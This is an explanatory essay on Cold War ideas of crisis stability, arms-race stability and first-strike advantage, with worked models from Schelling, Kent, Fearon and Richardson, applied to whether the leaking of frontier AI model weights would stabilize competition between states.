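# How leaked AI models affect crisis stability, arms-race stability and the advantage of moving first

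## What did Cold War strategists mean by stability?

In nuclear strategy, "strategic stability" in its narrow sense describes a relationship between two armed rivals in which neither has a reason to strike first in a crisis or to keep enlarging its arsenal because of the other. American strategists developed the idea in the late 1950s and early 1960s, while the United States and the Soviet Union were acquiring long-range missiles with thermonuclear warheads, and it later shaped the arms treaties between them. Writers on artificial intelligence have since borrowed the term. Some claim that great powers would compete over AI more calmly if spies were likely to steal the most advanced systems, because no country could then keep a lead for long. Whether they are right depends a good deal on which kind of stability they mean, since nuclear strategists had already found more than one.

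### The worry about vulnerable bombers

Deterrence means keeping an adversary from attacking by making sure it would lose more than it could gain. In the 1950s, most people who wrote about nuclear weapons thought deterrence was more or less automatic, because both superpowers had the bomb and each could ruin the other. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer compared the superpowers to two scorpions in a bottle.

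Albert Wohlstetter was an analyst at RAND, a Californian research institute that worked for the US Air Force. His paper *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) argued that deterrence was less secure than people assumed, because they counted the weapons each side had before an attack instead of those that would survive it. A first strike is the opening nuclear attack, and a second strike is retaliation by the side that was attacked. A country capable of a devastating first strike can still be nearly helpless if it is hit first. Deterrence therefore depends on second-strike capability, meaning forces that can still retaliate after an attack.

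One journalist had written that even if the Russians had ten thousand nuclear missiles and the Americans only ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers, it would still be madness for the Russians to attack. Wohlstetter replied that the ten bombs would almost certainly never reach their targets. Even if the bombers were at ten separate, heavily sheltered points, he put each one's chance of surviving at about one in a million. The real American force was much bigger, but it consisted mostly of bombers, which were usually on the ground. Congressional hearings had put their average flying time at 31 hours a month, or about four percent of the time, and some of those flights carried no bombs. Many people believed instead that a third of the bombers were in the air and ready for combat at any moment. The Air Force could not solve the problem simply by spreading its planes over more bases, because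 a squadron of heavy bombers cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, while an intercontinental missile that might destroy it cost perhaps sixteen million. Even allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the defender would have to spend at least ten times as much as the attacker.

Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force, of which surviving an attack was only one. The force also had to run safely and affordably in peacetime, receive the decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory with enough fuel, get through the air defences and destroy targets that might have shelters. Each weapon did well at some of these and badly at others. The Polaris missile submarine, then under development, would be hard to find, but for the same reason it would be hard to send orders to.

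Wohlstetter's most awkward example was the Thor and Jupiter, medium-range missiles that the United States was preparing to station with its European allies. They were unlikely to survive an attack because they would be close to the Soviet Union, took time to fuel and, according to press reports, would have no bomb-proof shelters. But they were well placed for counterforce, which means attacking the other side's military forces, especially its nuclear weapons. A force that can destroy the enemy's missiles but can't survive an attack is useful mainly for striking first. Soviet planners would probably notice this, and Wohlstetter thought such a force would tend to provoke a war rather than deter one.

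Political scientists call this kind of trap a security dilemma. The steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, and the other responds. Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, pairs it with the opposite danger, that a government that only ever reassures its rival may fail to deter it. Threats and insecurity may have brought on war in 1914, but British conciliation of Germany brought on another in 1939.

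Wohlstetter compared the worst case to a gun duel in a Western. If each side can destroy the other's retaliatory forces by striking first, only the side that strikes first has a reasonable hope of surviving. He did not think the horror of nuclear war would necessarily deter an attack. The Soviet Union had lost more than twenty million people in the Second World War and recovered, and its leaders might one day judge a surprise attack less risky than waiting for a defeat or for an American attack. His distinction between striking first and striking second has held up much better than this forecast, which was too gloomy for its decade. According to *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, a recent reassessment of Cold War strategy, the United States still had an overwhelming superiority in strategic nuclear firepower in 1963.

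### Stability as an aim of arms control

The economist Thomas Schelling extended this worry about American airfields into a theory that covered both sides. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), which became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), modelled how each side's fear of attack could increase the other's.

The policy implications were unusual for the time, because disarmament had meant reducing the number of weapons, eventually to zero. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, a 1960 essay reprinted in 2005, Schelling argued that two enemies share an interest in reducing the advantage of striking first, because that advantage makes war more likely even when both sides have it. A country could therefore benefit from giving up some of its own capacity for surprise attack if the other side lost the same capacity. This didn't require trust, and Schelling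 suspected that the two governments would understand each other better if they openly admitted that they didn't trust each other.

By this standard, a missile that can hit a city but not a missile silo helps stability, because it can punish an attacker but can't disarm a victim. Missile submarines help if they are mainly good at surviving, but do harm if they are mainly good at getting close for a strike without warning. A reconnaissance satellite may give a defender warning or an attacker his targets. Schelling expected a measure's effect on stability to have little to do with whether it meant more weapons or fewer, and in *The Strategy of Conflict* he used a limit on missile numbers as an example. In a hypothetical case, two sides have equal numbers of missiles, and one side fires all of its missiles at the other's, one at each, with an even chance of destroying each target. About 10 missiles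 survive out of 20, and about 200 out of 400. If retaliation needs 100 missiles to be terrible, the larger arsenals are safer.

*Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), which Schelling wrote with Morton Halperin, made stability the general aim. Karpavičiūtė (2019), in *Strategic Stability*, quotes their definition, under which war is unlikely because neither government would gain by attacking first, and that judgement is also "reasonably secure against shocks, alarms and perturbations". The second condition matters as much as the first, because two governments with exactly equal forces can still go to war over a false alarm. Schelling had already written in 1958 that deterrence depends on the stability of the balance, whether or not the balance is symmetrical.

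Historians have been less impressed. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* makes the case that the early theorists leaned on bad history. They took Pearl Harbor for a bolt from the blue, when both governments had known for months that American demands on Japan made war very likely, and they took July 1914 for a war that mobilization timetables had started, when most historians now see deliberate political choices. The essay also catches Schelling advising President Kennedy, in the Berlin crisis of 1961, to plan for nuclear use as a way of raising the shared risk and bargaining over it, which is hard to describe as stabilizing. And American governments had their own reasons to want less stability than the theory prescribed. They had promised to defend Western Europe against larger conventional forces, if need be by using nuclear weapons first, and a threat of first use is hard to believe once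 first use has become suicidal. (Jervis thinks this less of a problem than it sounds, because any fighting between nuclear powers might escalate whether or not anyone meant it to.)

The historical criticism is fair when applied to the theory's more exaggerated claims. It is weaker against the modest version, in which politics brings two states close to war and vulnerable weapons then lead them to start fighting, because that version doesn't depend on any claim about what causes most wars.

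### Pinning the term down

Governments have used "strategic stability" to describe almost anything they approve of. *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (Acton, 2013) reports three definitions distinguished by Edward Warner, who represented the US Secretary of Defense at the New START arms talks. The narrowest is that states have no incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build up their nuclear forces. A broader definition is that nuclear-armed states are not fighting each other. The broadest is that states get on peacefully, regionally or globally. A bitter trade dispute would damage strategic stability in the broadest sense but not in the narrowest.

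James Acton, a nuclear policy analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, uses an even narrower definition. For him, a crisis is unstable only if fear of an imminent nuclear attack gives one side a reason to go nuclear first, or if that side perceives such a reason. If a general has an incentive to use a nuclear weapon first to stop a losing tank battle, the situation is unstable under Warner's definition, but not under Acton's unless the general also fears an imminent nuclear attack.

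The word "perceives" matters too. Acton notes that potential adversaries of the United States worry that its precise conventional missiles could destroy much of their nuclear force on the ground and that its missile defences could then intercept the rest. That fear could push a government towards striking early, whether or not it is technically justified.

First-strike stability is a narrower idea within crisis stability. It depends only on the forces themselves: how accurate the missiles are, how hard the silos are and how good the interceptors are. These determine how much striking first would improve the result. Cold War analysts modelled first-strike stability at great length because they could quantify it, which they couldn't do for panic, bad advice or a misread signal. Acton treats it as necessary for crisis stability but far from sufficient.

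Acton says arms-race stability exists when neither side has or perceives an incentive to enlarge or improve its nuclear force out of the same fear, that an opponent would gain a meaningful advantage by going first in a crisis. This lets him treat crisis stability and arms-race stability as one phenomenon on different timescales, but it ties arms racing very closely to nuclear first strikes. Under a looser definition that applies better to other technologies, an arms race is stable when neither side has or perceives a reason to enlarge or improve its forces in response to the other's. Neither definition treats building weapons for prestige or to satisfy domestic industry as arms-race instability.

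The two superpowers came close to the narrow sense in a joint statement of 1 June 1990, which the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library (1990) reproduces. The statement doesn't define strategic stability, but it lists the means of achieving it, which are agreements that improve the survivability of forces, remove incentives for a nuclear first strike and set an appropriate relationship between offensive and defensive weapons. The two sides also agreed to aim for fewer warheads on each missile, which reduces the gain from striking first. If a missile carries ten warheads and an attacker uses two on each enemy silo, one missile can destroy up to five others, each of which may carry ten warheads. With single-warhead missiles, the attacker uses two missiles to destroy one. Most of the statement is about crises, but the two sides also addressed arms racing by promising to exchange information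 every January on planned changes in the numbers of weapons, so that neither would need to build weapons based on guesses about the other's plans.

Russian and Chinese usage is less settled. Acton found that Russian officials applied the term to missile defence, which fits the narrow sense, and to imbalances in conventional forces, which do not. Much of the Chinese literature treats balance and symmetry as part of the concept, and concludes that it cannot apply directly to a relationship as unequal as China's with the United States. This is nearly the opposite of Schelling's view that symmetry was irrelevant. Usage may have changed since Acton wrote in 2013, but when an American author proposes "stability" as a goal that Beijing ought to share, Chinese readers may understand the word differently.

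### Pre-emption and prevention

Pre-emption is attacking first because the other side seems about to attack. Prevention is attacking first because a state expects the balance of power to worsen later, even though nobody is about to attack.

Israel supplies the usual examples of pre-emption and prevention. In May 1967 Egypt moved its army into Sinai, sent away the United Nations peacekeepers and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. On 5 June the Israeli air force destroyed most of Egypt's aircraft on the ground, which Israel's leaders justified as forestalling an attack. Historians still argue over whether Egypt would have attacked, but the strike counts as pre-emptive because of the belief that it might. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad, which had not yet begun to operate. That strike was preventive because the Israeli government feared a bomb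 some years off, not an imminent attack with one.

No state has ever used a nuclear weapon because it feared an imminent nuclear attack, but states have planned to do so. According to Acton, early American war planning relied heavily on pre-empting a Soviet attack, and Soviet planning in the 1960s relied entirely on pre-empting an American one, partly because Moscow was convinced that Washington planned to pre-empt too.

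Pre-emption and preventive war call for different remedies. Survivable forces weaken the motive for pre-emption because they reduce the first-strike advantage, the gain from attacking first rather than being attacked first. They do less to restrain a government that expects to be much weaker in five years. Jervis points out that the early arms controllers concentrated on the first-strike advantage and on how likely war seemed, and left out what each state expected continued peace to be worth. A state that expects peace to leave it worse off may see a reason for preventive war.

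A first-strike advantage also differs from a first-mover advantage, which is the gain from reaching a capability before a rival does. The Soviet Union won enormous prestige by putting the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit in 1957, but the satellite could not destroy American bombers in a first strike.

### What a leak might stabilize

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Anyone who has its model weights, the numerical parameters set by training, and enough computing power can run it. Leakage means any unauthorized transfer of a frontier model's capability to a rival, above all by theft of the weights. A rival can also gain some of the capability by distillation, which means training its own model on the stronger model's outputs. Either kind of leak can shorten the lead, the number of months by which one side's best usable model is ahead of the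 other's. The trailing side's lag is the same gap. Someone who says that leaks stabilize AI competition could therefore mean any of three things, and any one of them could be true while the others are false. The first is that governments that expect theft might spend less on a lead they cannot keep, which would help arms-race stability. The second is that a rival with a copy might feel less pressure to strike first in a confrontation, which would help crisis stability, although a copy that made it easier to find the other side's missile submarines would harm it. The third is about prevention. A government that expects to catch up might see less reason to sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres before the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority large enough to impose its will on all rivals.

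## When does striking first look better than waiting?

Schelling (1980), in the later edition of *The Strategy of Conflict*, opens the chapter on surprise attack with a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder means to shoot, or may think the householder expects *him* to shoot, and so on without end. Schelling wanted to know whether two rational people could keep increasing each other's fear in this way. If they could, a temptation too small to justify an attack by itself might still lead to war.

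### The burglar, worked out

Schelling first tried listing each player's suspicions: the chance that the other player wants to shoot, the chance that he thinks I want to, the chance that he thinks I think he wants to. He gave this up because each item was a separate guess, unconnected to the others. Instead he gave each player a single number, P, the probability that the player attacks even when he has chosen not to. P might represent madness, a mistake about what the player really wants, or an accidental bomber launch. Both players know both numbers, and any further fear of attack must follow from these and the payoffs.

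In his example, the payoffs are as follows, with your own payoff first in each pair.

| | The other attacks | The other waits |
|---|---|---|
| You attack | 0, 0 | 0.5, −0.5 |
| You wait | −0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 |

Peace is the best outcome for both players, so if they were sure of each other, both would wait. Now suppose the other player has chosen to wait but may attack anyway with probability P. If you attack, you gain 0.5 if you catch him unprepared, which has probability 1 − P, and get 0 if he attacks too. If you wait, you get 1 with probability 1 − P and lose 0.5 with probability P. Attacking is better once P is above 0.5. More generally, if the attacker gains h from a successful surprise and the victim loses h, attacking is better once P is above 1 − h. If h is 0.9, a little over a ten percent chance of an irrational attack is enough to make striking first the better choice.

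When P is 0.2 for both players, both wait. The risk of an accident reduces the value of the game to each from 1 to 0.64, but it doesn't make either choose to attack. When P is 0.8 for both, both attack. When P is 0.8 for one and 0.2 for the other, the steadier player attacks in self-defence, and the erratic one foresees this and attacks too. So the fears don't compound. If neither of the original probabilities is high enough to make someone attack, both players can see that neither will choose to. Schelling got the same answer when he let the players take turns. The risk of an accident accumulates over the rounds, but if it is too high for either player, whoever moves first attacks at once, and otherwise nobody chooses to attack.

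He did find the kind of spiral he had set out to explain when he considered nervous people. If my fright makes me more likely to shoot, and you can see that I am frightened, you become more frightened and more likely to shoot, which frightens me further. Each person's chance of shooting rises with the other's, though neither is calculating a best strategy.

A rational government can behave in the same way if it relies on an imperfect warning system. Its radar operators may mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or the reverse. For a given budget, a rule that makes one error rarer makes the other more common. A government that becomes more afraid of attack will sensibly require less evidence before it retaliates, which makes it more likely to retaliate after a false alarm. Its rival notices the added danger and requires less evidence too. Schelling showed that these adjustments may settle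 down or run out of control, depending partly on how fast false alarms increase as the warning system becomes more sensitive.

Schelling's model also implies that a country can gain by making itself worse at surprise attack, even if its rival does nothing in return. If the other player's P is 0.6, attacking is worth 0.2 to you and waiting only 0.1, so you attack, and both players end up with nothing. But if the other player had an alarm system so good that you could never surprise him, attacking would be worth zero. You would wait, and he would know it, so you would gain by buying him the alarm system yourself. Schelling compares this to two distrustful business partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should pay for it.

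### A threshold for striking

A simpler calculation shows how weapons affect the decision. Suppose a government expects to lose *a* if it strikes first and *b* if its rival does, and believes there is a probability *q* that the rival is about to strike. Continued peace counts as a loss of zero. The government's expected loss is then *a* if it strikes and *qb* if it waits, so striking looks better when *q* is greater than *a*/*b*.

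Suppose, using invented numbers, that the rival's forces are mostly submarines at sea. A first strike would miss most of them and the retaliation would be terrible, so *a* is 90 and *b* is 100. Striking would make sense only if the government were more than 90 percent sure that an attack was imminent. If the rival instead kept its bombers parked in rows on a few airfields, a first strike would destroy most of them, so *a* would be 20 while *b* would still be 100. Striking would then make sense if the government put the chance of attack above 20 percent. A government that put it at 30 percent would wait in the first case and strike in the second.

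A government's *a* is small because its rival's forces are weak, not because its own are. A country that protects its missiles therefore gives its rival less reason to strike, and any technology, including AI, that made hidden forces easier to find would give the rival more reason. But protecting one side's forces is not enough to prevent a first strike. Suppose that country X has submarines at sea and country Y has bombers on open airfields. Y's threshold for striking is 0.9, because it can't disarm X, but X's threshold is 0.2. If X thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Y will launch a surprise attack, X should strike. If Y's generals can work this out, they will be nearly certain that X will attack. That probability is above even their threshold of 0.9, so they should strike too.

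Counting peace as a loss of zero is a strong assumption. A government that expects to become weaker may count continued peace as a loss of *w*, which makes the threshold (*a* − *w*)/(*b* − *w*). With *a* at 20, *b* at 100 and *w* at 10, the threshold falls from 20 percent to about 11. If *w* is greater than *a*, striking looks better than waiting even when the government is certain that nobody is about to attack it. Its motive is then prevention rather than pre-emption.

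The threshold also leaves out the possibility of giving way. In *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, Robert Powell (1989) analysed a crisis as a game in which a state can attack, let the crisis go on or end it by submitting. The option to submit makes a first-strike advantage much less dangerous than it looks. Suppose that conceding the disputed issue would mean a loss of 30. If *a* is 90 and *b* is 100, striking first is better than going second, but a government that was certain of an attack would still rather concede than strike. Its rival, knowing this, has less reason to fear it. The crisis becomes unstable when striking first is better than conceding, as it would be if *a* were 20. Conceding only helps if the rival hears of it in time, believes it and calls off the attack, which may be difficult when missiles take half an hour to arrive.

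### When no peaceful bargain is left

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) asked why states ever fight. War destroys things that both sides value, so there should usually be some settlement that both prefer to fighting. An advantage to striking first can remove every such settlement.

Suppose states A and B are dividing something worth 1, such as a territory, and the winner of a war would take all of it. A wins with probability p_f if it strikes first and with a lower probability, p_s, if B does. War reduces A's payoff by c_A and B's by c_B. Let x be A's share in a peaceful settlement.

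A can get p_f − c_A on average by attacking, so it will keep the peace only if x is at least that much. B wins with probability 1 − p_s when it strikes first, so it can get 1 − p_s − c_B by attacking. It will keep the peace only if its own share, 1 − x, is at least that much, which means that x can be no more than p_s + c_B. A share that satisfies both states exists only if p_f − c_A is no greater than p_s + c_B. Rearranged, the condition is

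p_f − p_s ≤ c_A + c_B.

The left side is the first-strike advantage, and the right side is the total cost of war. Suppose that war costs each state 0.15. If A wins with probability 0.6 when it strikes first and 0.4 when it strikes second, A needs a share of at least 0.45, and B will accept A having up to 0.55. Any settlement in between will hold. If A's chances are instead 0.8 and 0.3, A needs at least 0.65, but B will accept A having no more than 0.45. The first-strike advantage is now 0.5, which exceeds the total cost of 0.3, so no settlement will hold. Both states might be better off if they could bind themselves to a division, but neither can trust the other not to attack.

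First-strike advantages do some harm even before they reach this point. The range of acceptable settlements in this example is 0.3 wide with no first-strike advantage, but only 0.1 wide in the first case above. A narrower range leaves less room for a government to misjudge how much its opponent will accept.

In this condition, c_A is A's cost in a war that A starts, and c_B is B's cost in a war that B starts. If each of these costs is half of what the states are fighting over, the right side is 1. The difference between two probabilities can never be greater than that, so a bargain exists. But a nuclear first strike is attractive mainly because it might reduce these costs, by destroying the weapons that would have done the damage. Forces that can survive an attack keep the costs high for whoever attacks, so they preserve the bargain.

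### Putting a number on it

Glenn Kent, an Air Force general who later worked at RAND, tried to measure the temptation to strike first for real American and Soviet forces. In his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense* (RAND, 2008), he explains that analysts usually judged deterrence by comparing what the Soviet Union would lose by attacking with what it would lose by not attacking, which they assumed was nothing. Kent thought that in a crisis Soviet leaders might instead compare what they would lose by striking first with what they would lose by striking second, multiplied by the chance that the United States would strike first. American leaders might be making the same comparison.

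He and David Thaler built an index on this idea in RAND's *First-Strike Stability* (1989). They started by calculating how many weapons each side would have left after a first strike. The attacker hits targets in order, from the most rewarding to the least: submarines in port, bombers on the ground, missiles in silos, and finally the stretches of sky or ocean where bombers and submarines might be. Each step uses up some of the attacker's weapons and destroys some of the victim's. Both sides can then aim their remaining weapons at what Kent called the other's "value", meaning its population, war industry, leadership and forces for fighting abroad. Kent estimated that 2,000 weapons could destroy 80 percent of American value but only about 55 percent of Soviet value, because American value was more concentrated.

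The cost of a war to side A was then

cost to A = D_A + λ × (1 − D_B),

where D_A and D_B are the fractions of each side's value destroyed. The second term counts as a cost whatever A fails to destroy on the other side. Kent set the weight λ at 0.3 because he assumed that each government would care more about its own survival than about the enemy's destruction. If both sides lose 70 percent, the cost to each is 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30, or 0.79.

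To get the index, they divided each side's cost of going first by its cost of going second, and multiplied the two ratios:

index = (US cost going first ÷ US cost going second) × (Soviet cost going first ÷ Soviet cost going second).

If neither side can reduce its cost by striking first, both ratios are 1 and so is the index. If either side could attack at no cost to itself, the index is 0. Suppose that whoever strikes first loses 70 percent of its value and whoever strikes second loses 80 percent. Going first then costs 0.76 and going second costs 0.89, so each ratio is about 0.85 and the index is 0.73. If whoever strikes first instead loses only 20 percent, and the other side still loses 80 percent, the costs are 0.26 and 1.04, each ratio is 0.25, and the index falls to 0.06.

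Each ratio is *a*/*b* from the earlier example, except that the losses now include a penalty for leaving the enemy standing. The index is therefore the product of the two sides' thresholds for striking. Its drawback is that two mildly tempted governments, each with a ratio of 0.5, get the same score as a pair in which one is strongly tempted and the other isn't tempted at all. Kent used the index mainly to compare sets of forces and didn't treat any particular score as safe.

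The results were unwelcome to many people. Amid much alarm about vulnerable missiles, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988), in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, had already found no undue instability in the superpowers' forces at the time. They also found that cutting numbers did little for stability and could reduce it, because the types of weapon and how each side based them mattered more. For example, a country that scraps some of its missile submarines without keeping a larger share of the rest at sea loses part of the force that an attacker can't find. Kent admits in his RAND memoir that the team decided not to emphasize one finding, that some cheating on arms treaties would be stabilizing. If each side knew that the other had extra missiles but not where they were, those missiles would be safe from a first strike.

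Missile defences can also make striking first look better than waiting. In a hypothetical case in the memoir, each side can shoot down 3,800 incoming warheads. If the United States strikes first, none of its 1,500 silo-killing warheads gets through, and the Soviet Union retaliates with 7,000 warheads, of which 3,200 reach their targets. If the Soviet Union strikes first, 1,200 of its 5,000 silo-killing warheads get through. The United States has 3,800 warheads left for its reply, and the Soviet defences stop them all. The Soviet Union is therefore assured of surviving a ballistic missile exchange only if it strikes first. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, concluded that nationwide defences built in competition with the other side's missiles would generally erode stability. They thought that a thinner defence against accidental launches or a third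 country's missiles might do no harm, but that the first phase of the planned American system was probably too large to count as one.

### What the index leaves out

Kent's most important omission is *q*, the fear that an attack is coming. He left it out knowingly, but leaving it out affects his advice. He recommended that both sides put their forces on alert early in a crisis, since submarines at sea and bombers ready to take off are harder to destroy. Acton points out that an alert can also send an unintended signal, and that dispersing weapons makes an accidental or unauthorized launch more likely. In August 1978, after two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the East Coast, the United States raised the alert level at five bomber bases and then dispersed aircraft from them. This made the bombers safer but could also have looked like preparation for an attack.

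An alert raises both the rival's *a* and its fear of attack, *q*. Suppose *b* is 100 and the alert raises *a* from 20 to 60, which raises the threshold from 20 percent to 60 percent. If the rival's fear of attack rises from 10 percent to 40 percent, the alert has made the crisis safer. If it rises to 70 percent, the alert has started a war. Kent's index rises by the same amount in both cases. His other advice, to have forces that are safe every day and need no alert, avoids this problem and is much better.

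The index also assumes that a frightened government would launch an all-out attack on the enemy's forces. Acton thinks it more likely that such a government would use a few nuclear weapons to scare its opponent into backing down, and he notes that only Russia comes close to being able to disarm the United States. Decision-makers also may not be weighing the consequences at all. In *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, Davis (1989) focused on decision-makers rather than weapons, and on how they might act out of desperation or fatalism.

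### How often states have pre-empted

Pre-emptive wars have been rare, which suggests that fear of attack is not a common cause of war. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth*, Dan Reiter (1995) examined the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 in the Correlates of War data, a standard list in political science. He counted a war as pre-emptive if the attacker started it mainly because it expected to be attacked in the near future. He found three: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. Historians dispute at least two of them.

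Part of the explanation is that striking first harms a country politically. On the morning of 6 October 1973, Israel's leaders knew that Egypt and Syria were about to attack. The air force wanted to strike first, but Prime Minister Golda Meir refused, largely because she feared that the United States would not help a country that had started the war. Striking first would have helped Israel militarily, but losing American support would have made *a* larger.

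Reiter's count is good evidence against the idea that states often stumble into war out of mutual fear. It is weaker evidence about nuclear crises, because none of the 67 wars was between two nuclear-armed states and because a list of wars leaves out crises in which frightened governments held back. On 18 October 1969, for instance, China's defence minister, Lin Biao, put the country's nuclear forces on alert because he thought a Soviet nuclear attack was imminent. China didn't strike, but it had no hope of disarming the Soviet Union, so its restraint is consistent with the threshold. To find out how much vulnerable forces matter, we would have to compare how often crises with strong and weak first-strike advantages ended in war.

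Some strategists have rejected this approach entirely. Acton quotes Stephen Prowse and Albert Wohlstetter, who complained in 1988 that it rested on the mistaken belief that countries attack each other mainly because they wrongly expect to be attacked. The objection is surprising from Wohlstetter, who had done more than almost anyone to make Americans worry about vulnerable bombers. More than two decades later, David Yost similarly objected that the theorists had treated the characteristics of forces as decisive. Karpavičiūtė also cites Yost for the view that strategic stability depends fundamentally on political factors, including the potential adversary's aims.

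Robert Jervis replied that arms controllers had never expected crisis instability to cause a war without a political conflict. Acton agrees that the causes of war are mainly political and says the theory's advocates never denied it. Schelling had written that weapons alone did not determine whether states fought, but were not neutral either.

Jervis and Acton have the stronger argument, though the two sides mostly address different parts of the same inequality. Politics mostly determines *q*, and when two countries are on good terms, *q* is so close to zero that neither is tempted to strike first, even if forces are very vulnerable. Britain and France could do each other terrible damage, for example, but nobody worries about it. Forces mostly determine *a*/*b*, which matters only when *q* is already high. The critics do have a point about priorities. Because *q* is almost always low, a government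 that wants to avoid war will usually gain more from settling a dispute than from moving its missiles, but it can't count on having settled every dispute before the next crisis.

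## What makes states keep building, and can that worsen while crises grow safer?

A government in a crisis must rely on the forces it already has, but between crises it can build more. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began writing equations for arms races while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. Few people knew of them until his book *Arms and Insecurity* came out in 1960, seven years after he died. *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) compares the equations' influence on the study of arms races to that of supply and demand on the study of markets.

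### Richardson's equations

Let x be the amount of arms that country A has, and y the amount that country B has. Richardson's equations are

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h.

The rate at which A's arms grow is dx/dt. A builds faster the more arms B has, and *k* measures how strongly A reacts. A builds more slowly the more arms it already has, because they are expensive, and *a* measures this "fatigue". The last term, *g*, is A's grievance against B. A positive *g* makes A arm whatever B does, and *g* is negative if A is content. In the equation for B, *l*, *b* and *h* correspond to *k*, *a* and *g*. (Here *a* and *b* are unrelated to the losses in the threshold for striking.)

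Both countries stop building when both rates are zero, which happens at

x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl) and y = (lg + ah)/(ab − kl).

The race settles at this point only if *ab* is greater than *kl*. Suppose B adds one unit of arms. A will then want *k*/*a* more units, the amount at which its extra fatigue cancels its extra fear. B will want *l*/*b* more units for each of those, or *kl*/*ab* in total. Each round is smaller than the last, and the building dies away, if *kl*/*ab* is less than one, but the rounds grow if it is more than one.

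The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, from Florida State University, give the proof. Any departure from the balance point changes over time as a mixture of two exponentials, e^(λt), whose two values of λ solve

λ² + (a + b)λ + (ab − kl) = 0.

Both solutions are real. Their sum is −(*a* + *b*) and their product is *ab* − *kl*. If the product is positive, both solutions must be negative, so the departure fades. If the product is negative, one solution is positive, and the departure grows without limit.

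Suppose that both countries have a fatigue of 2, a reaction of 1 and a grievance of 10, so that *ab* is 4 and *kl* is 1. If they start with no arms, each has 6.3 units after one year, 8.6 after two and 9.9 after five, and neither goes above 10. If each country instead has a fatigue of 1 and a reaction of 2, each has 17 units after one year, 64 after two and 1,474 after five.

A runaway race doesn't require ill will. Suppose fatigue is still 1 and reaction is still 2, but both countries are content, with *g* and *h* at −10. The balance point is now 10 units each, but it is unstable. If both countries start with 9 units, they disarm completely in a little over two years. If both start with 11, each has 158 after five years. Richardson suspected that people often mistook defensiveness for aggressive intentions, or in his terms, a large *k* for a large *g*.

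Richardson tested the equations on the defence budgets of France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. He assumed that the two alliances reacted equally strongly and tired equally fast, so that he could add the equations together. Their total spending rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. When he plotted each year's increase against the level of spending, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line, on which the increase would be zero at about £195 million. He took this to mean that goodwill between the alliances, which he measured by their trade, could offset £195 million of arms spending, and that spending in 1909 was just above that level. The excess then roughly doubled every year, from £4 million in 1909 to £10 million, £20 million, £44 million and £94 million.

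The fit is striking, but it rests on four points, and Smith notes that different causes would produce the same curve. Each government might have been responding to its own generals and arms manufacturers, or both alliances might have been responding to a third country. Later researchers found little evidence that equations of this type describe military spending reliably over time. India and Pakistan looked like the best case from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have stopped holding at about the time both countries went nuclear.

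Richardson said his equations described what people would do "if they did not stop to think". They do not include a decision to attack. "Unstable" in his sense means only that arms keep growing, which could in principle end in bankruptcy instead of war.

The equations are more useful for showing what a race depends on, such as the number of competitors. Suppose each country has a fatigue of 1 and reacts to each rival with a strength of 0.6. A race between two of them settles down, because 0.6 is less than 1. With three, each country reacts to two rivals with a combined strength of 1.2, which is greater than 1, so the race runs away. The outcome also depends on what each country reacts to. If each reacts only to the gap between its rival's arms and its own, the race always settles. Richardson thought that such rivalry had some effect but couldn't be the only factor, because arms races do occur.

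### When building is a sensible response

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis gave a better account of why countries react strongly or weakly. He asked how much a country must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. If 50 cents is enough, the country can offset an extra billion dollars with 500 million. Even if the rival feels threatened by that, it needs to add only 250 million, and the increases soon become trivial. If the defender needs $1.50 for each dollar, each increase is larger than the last. This is the same as Richardson's condition, but it also explains the size of *k*.

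Jervis also asked whether it is better to attack or to wait, given the forces both countries already have. He thought the answer mainly affected stability in a crisis, while the cost of offsetting a rival's weapons mainly affected arms races. An advantage in attacking first often goes together with a cost advantage for offense, since weapons that are good at attacking may also be good value for money, but it doesn't have to. For example, a fort might be a cheap way to counter an army, yet fall easily if the army arrives before the garrison does.

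Whether states keep building also depends on whether defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. If they do, a country that only wants to be left alone can buy defensive weapons without alarming anyone. Jervis thought the most dangerous situation was one in which attacking is easier than defending and the weapons look alike, because even a contented country must then arm as an aggressor would. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager, 2024) reports that a large literature follows Jervis in expecting more wars when attackers have the advantage, because aggressive states expect to succeed and peaceful ones may attack out of fear.

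Arming can still be rational. The political scientist Charles Glaser has argued that even a state that wants only security should sometimes race. His *Rational Theory of International Politics* (2010) gives three such situations: when attackers have the advantage, when a declining state faces a rising one, and when new technology makes the leading state's existing weapons obsolete. Britain was in the third situation in 1906, when it launched HMS *Dreadnought*. The battleship was so much better than its predecessors that Britain's large lead in older ships lost most of its value. Germany could now compete on more equal terms, so Britain had to start building again.

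Arming is self-defeating when the rival can cancel the gain and becomes more hostile. Germany's naval programme before 1914 is the usual example. Admiral Tirpitz hoped a large German fleet would make Britain more accommodating. Britain instead outbuilt Germany and settled its quarrels with France and Russia, so Germany spent heavily on ships and ended up in a worse strategic position. Glaser thinks many arms races have been mistakes of this kind, which wasted money, damaged relations and made war more likely.

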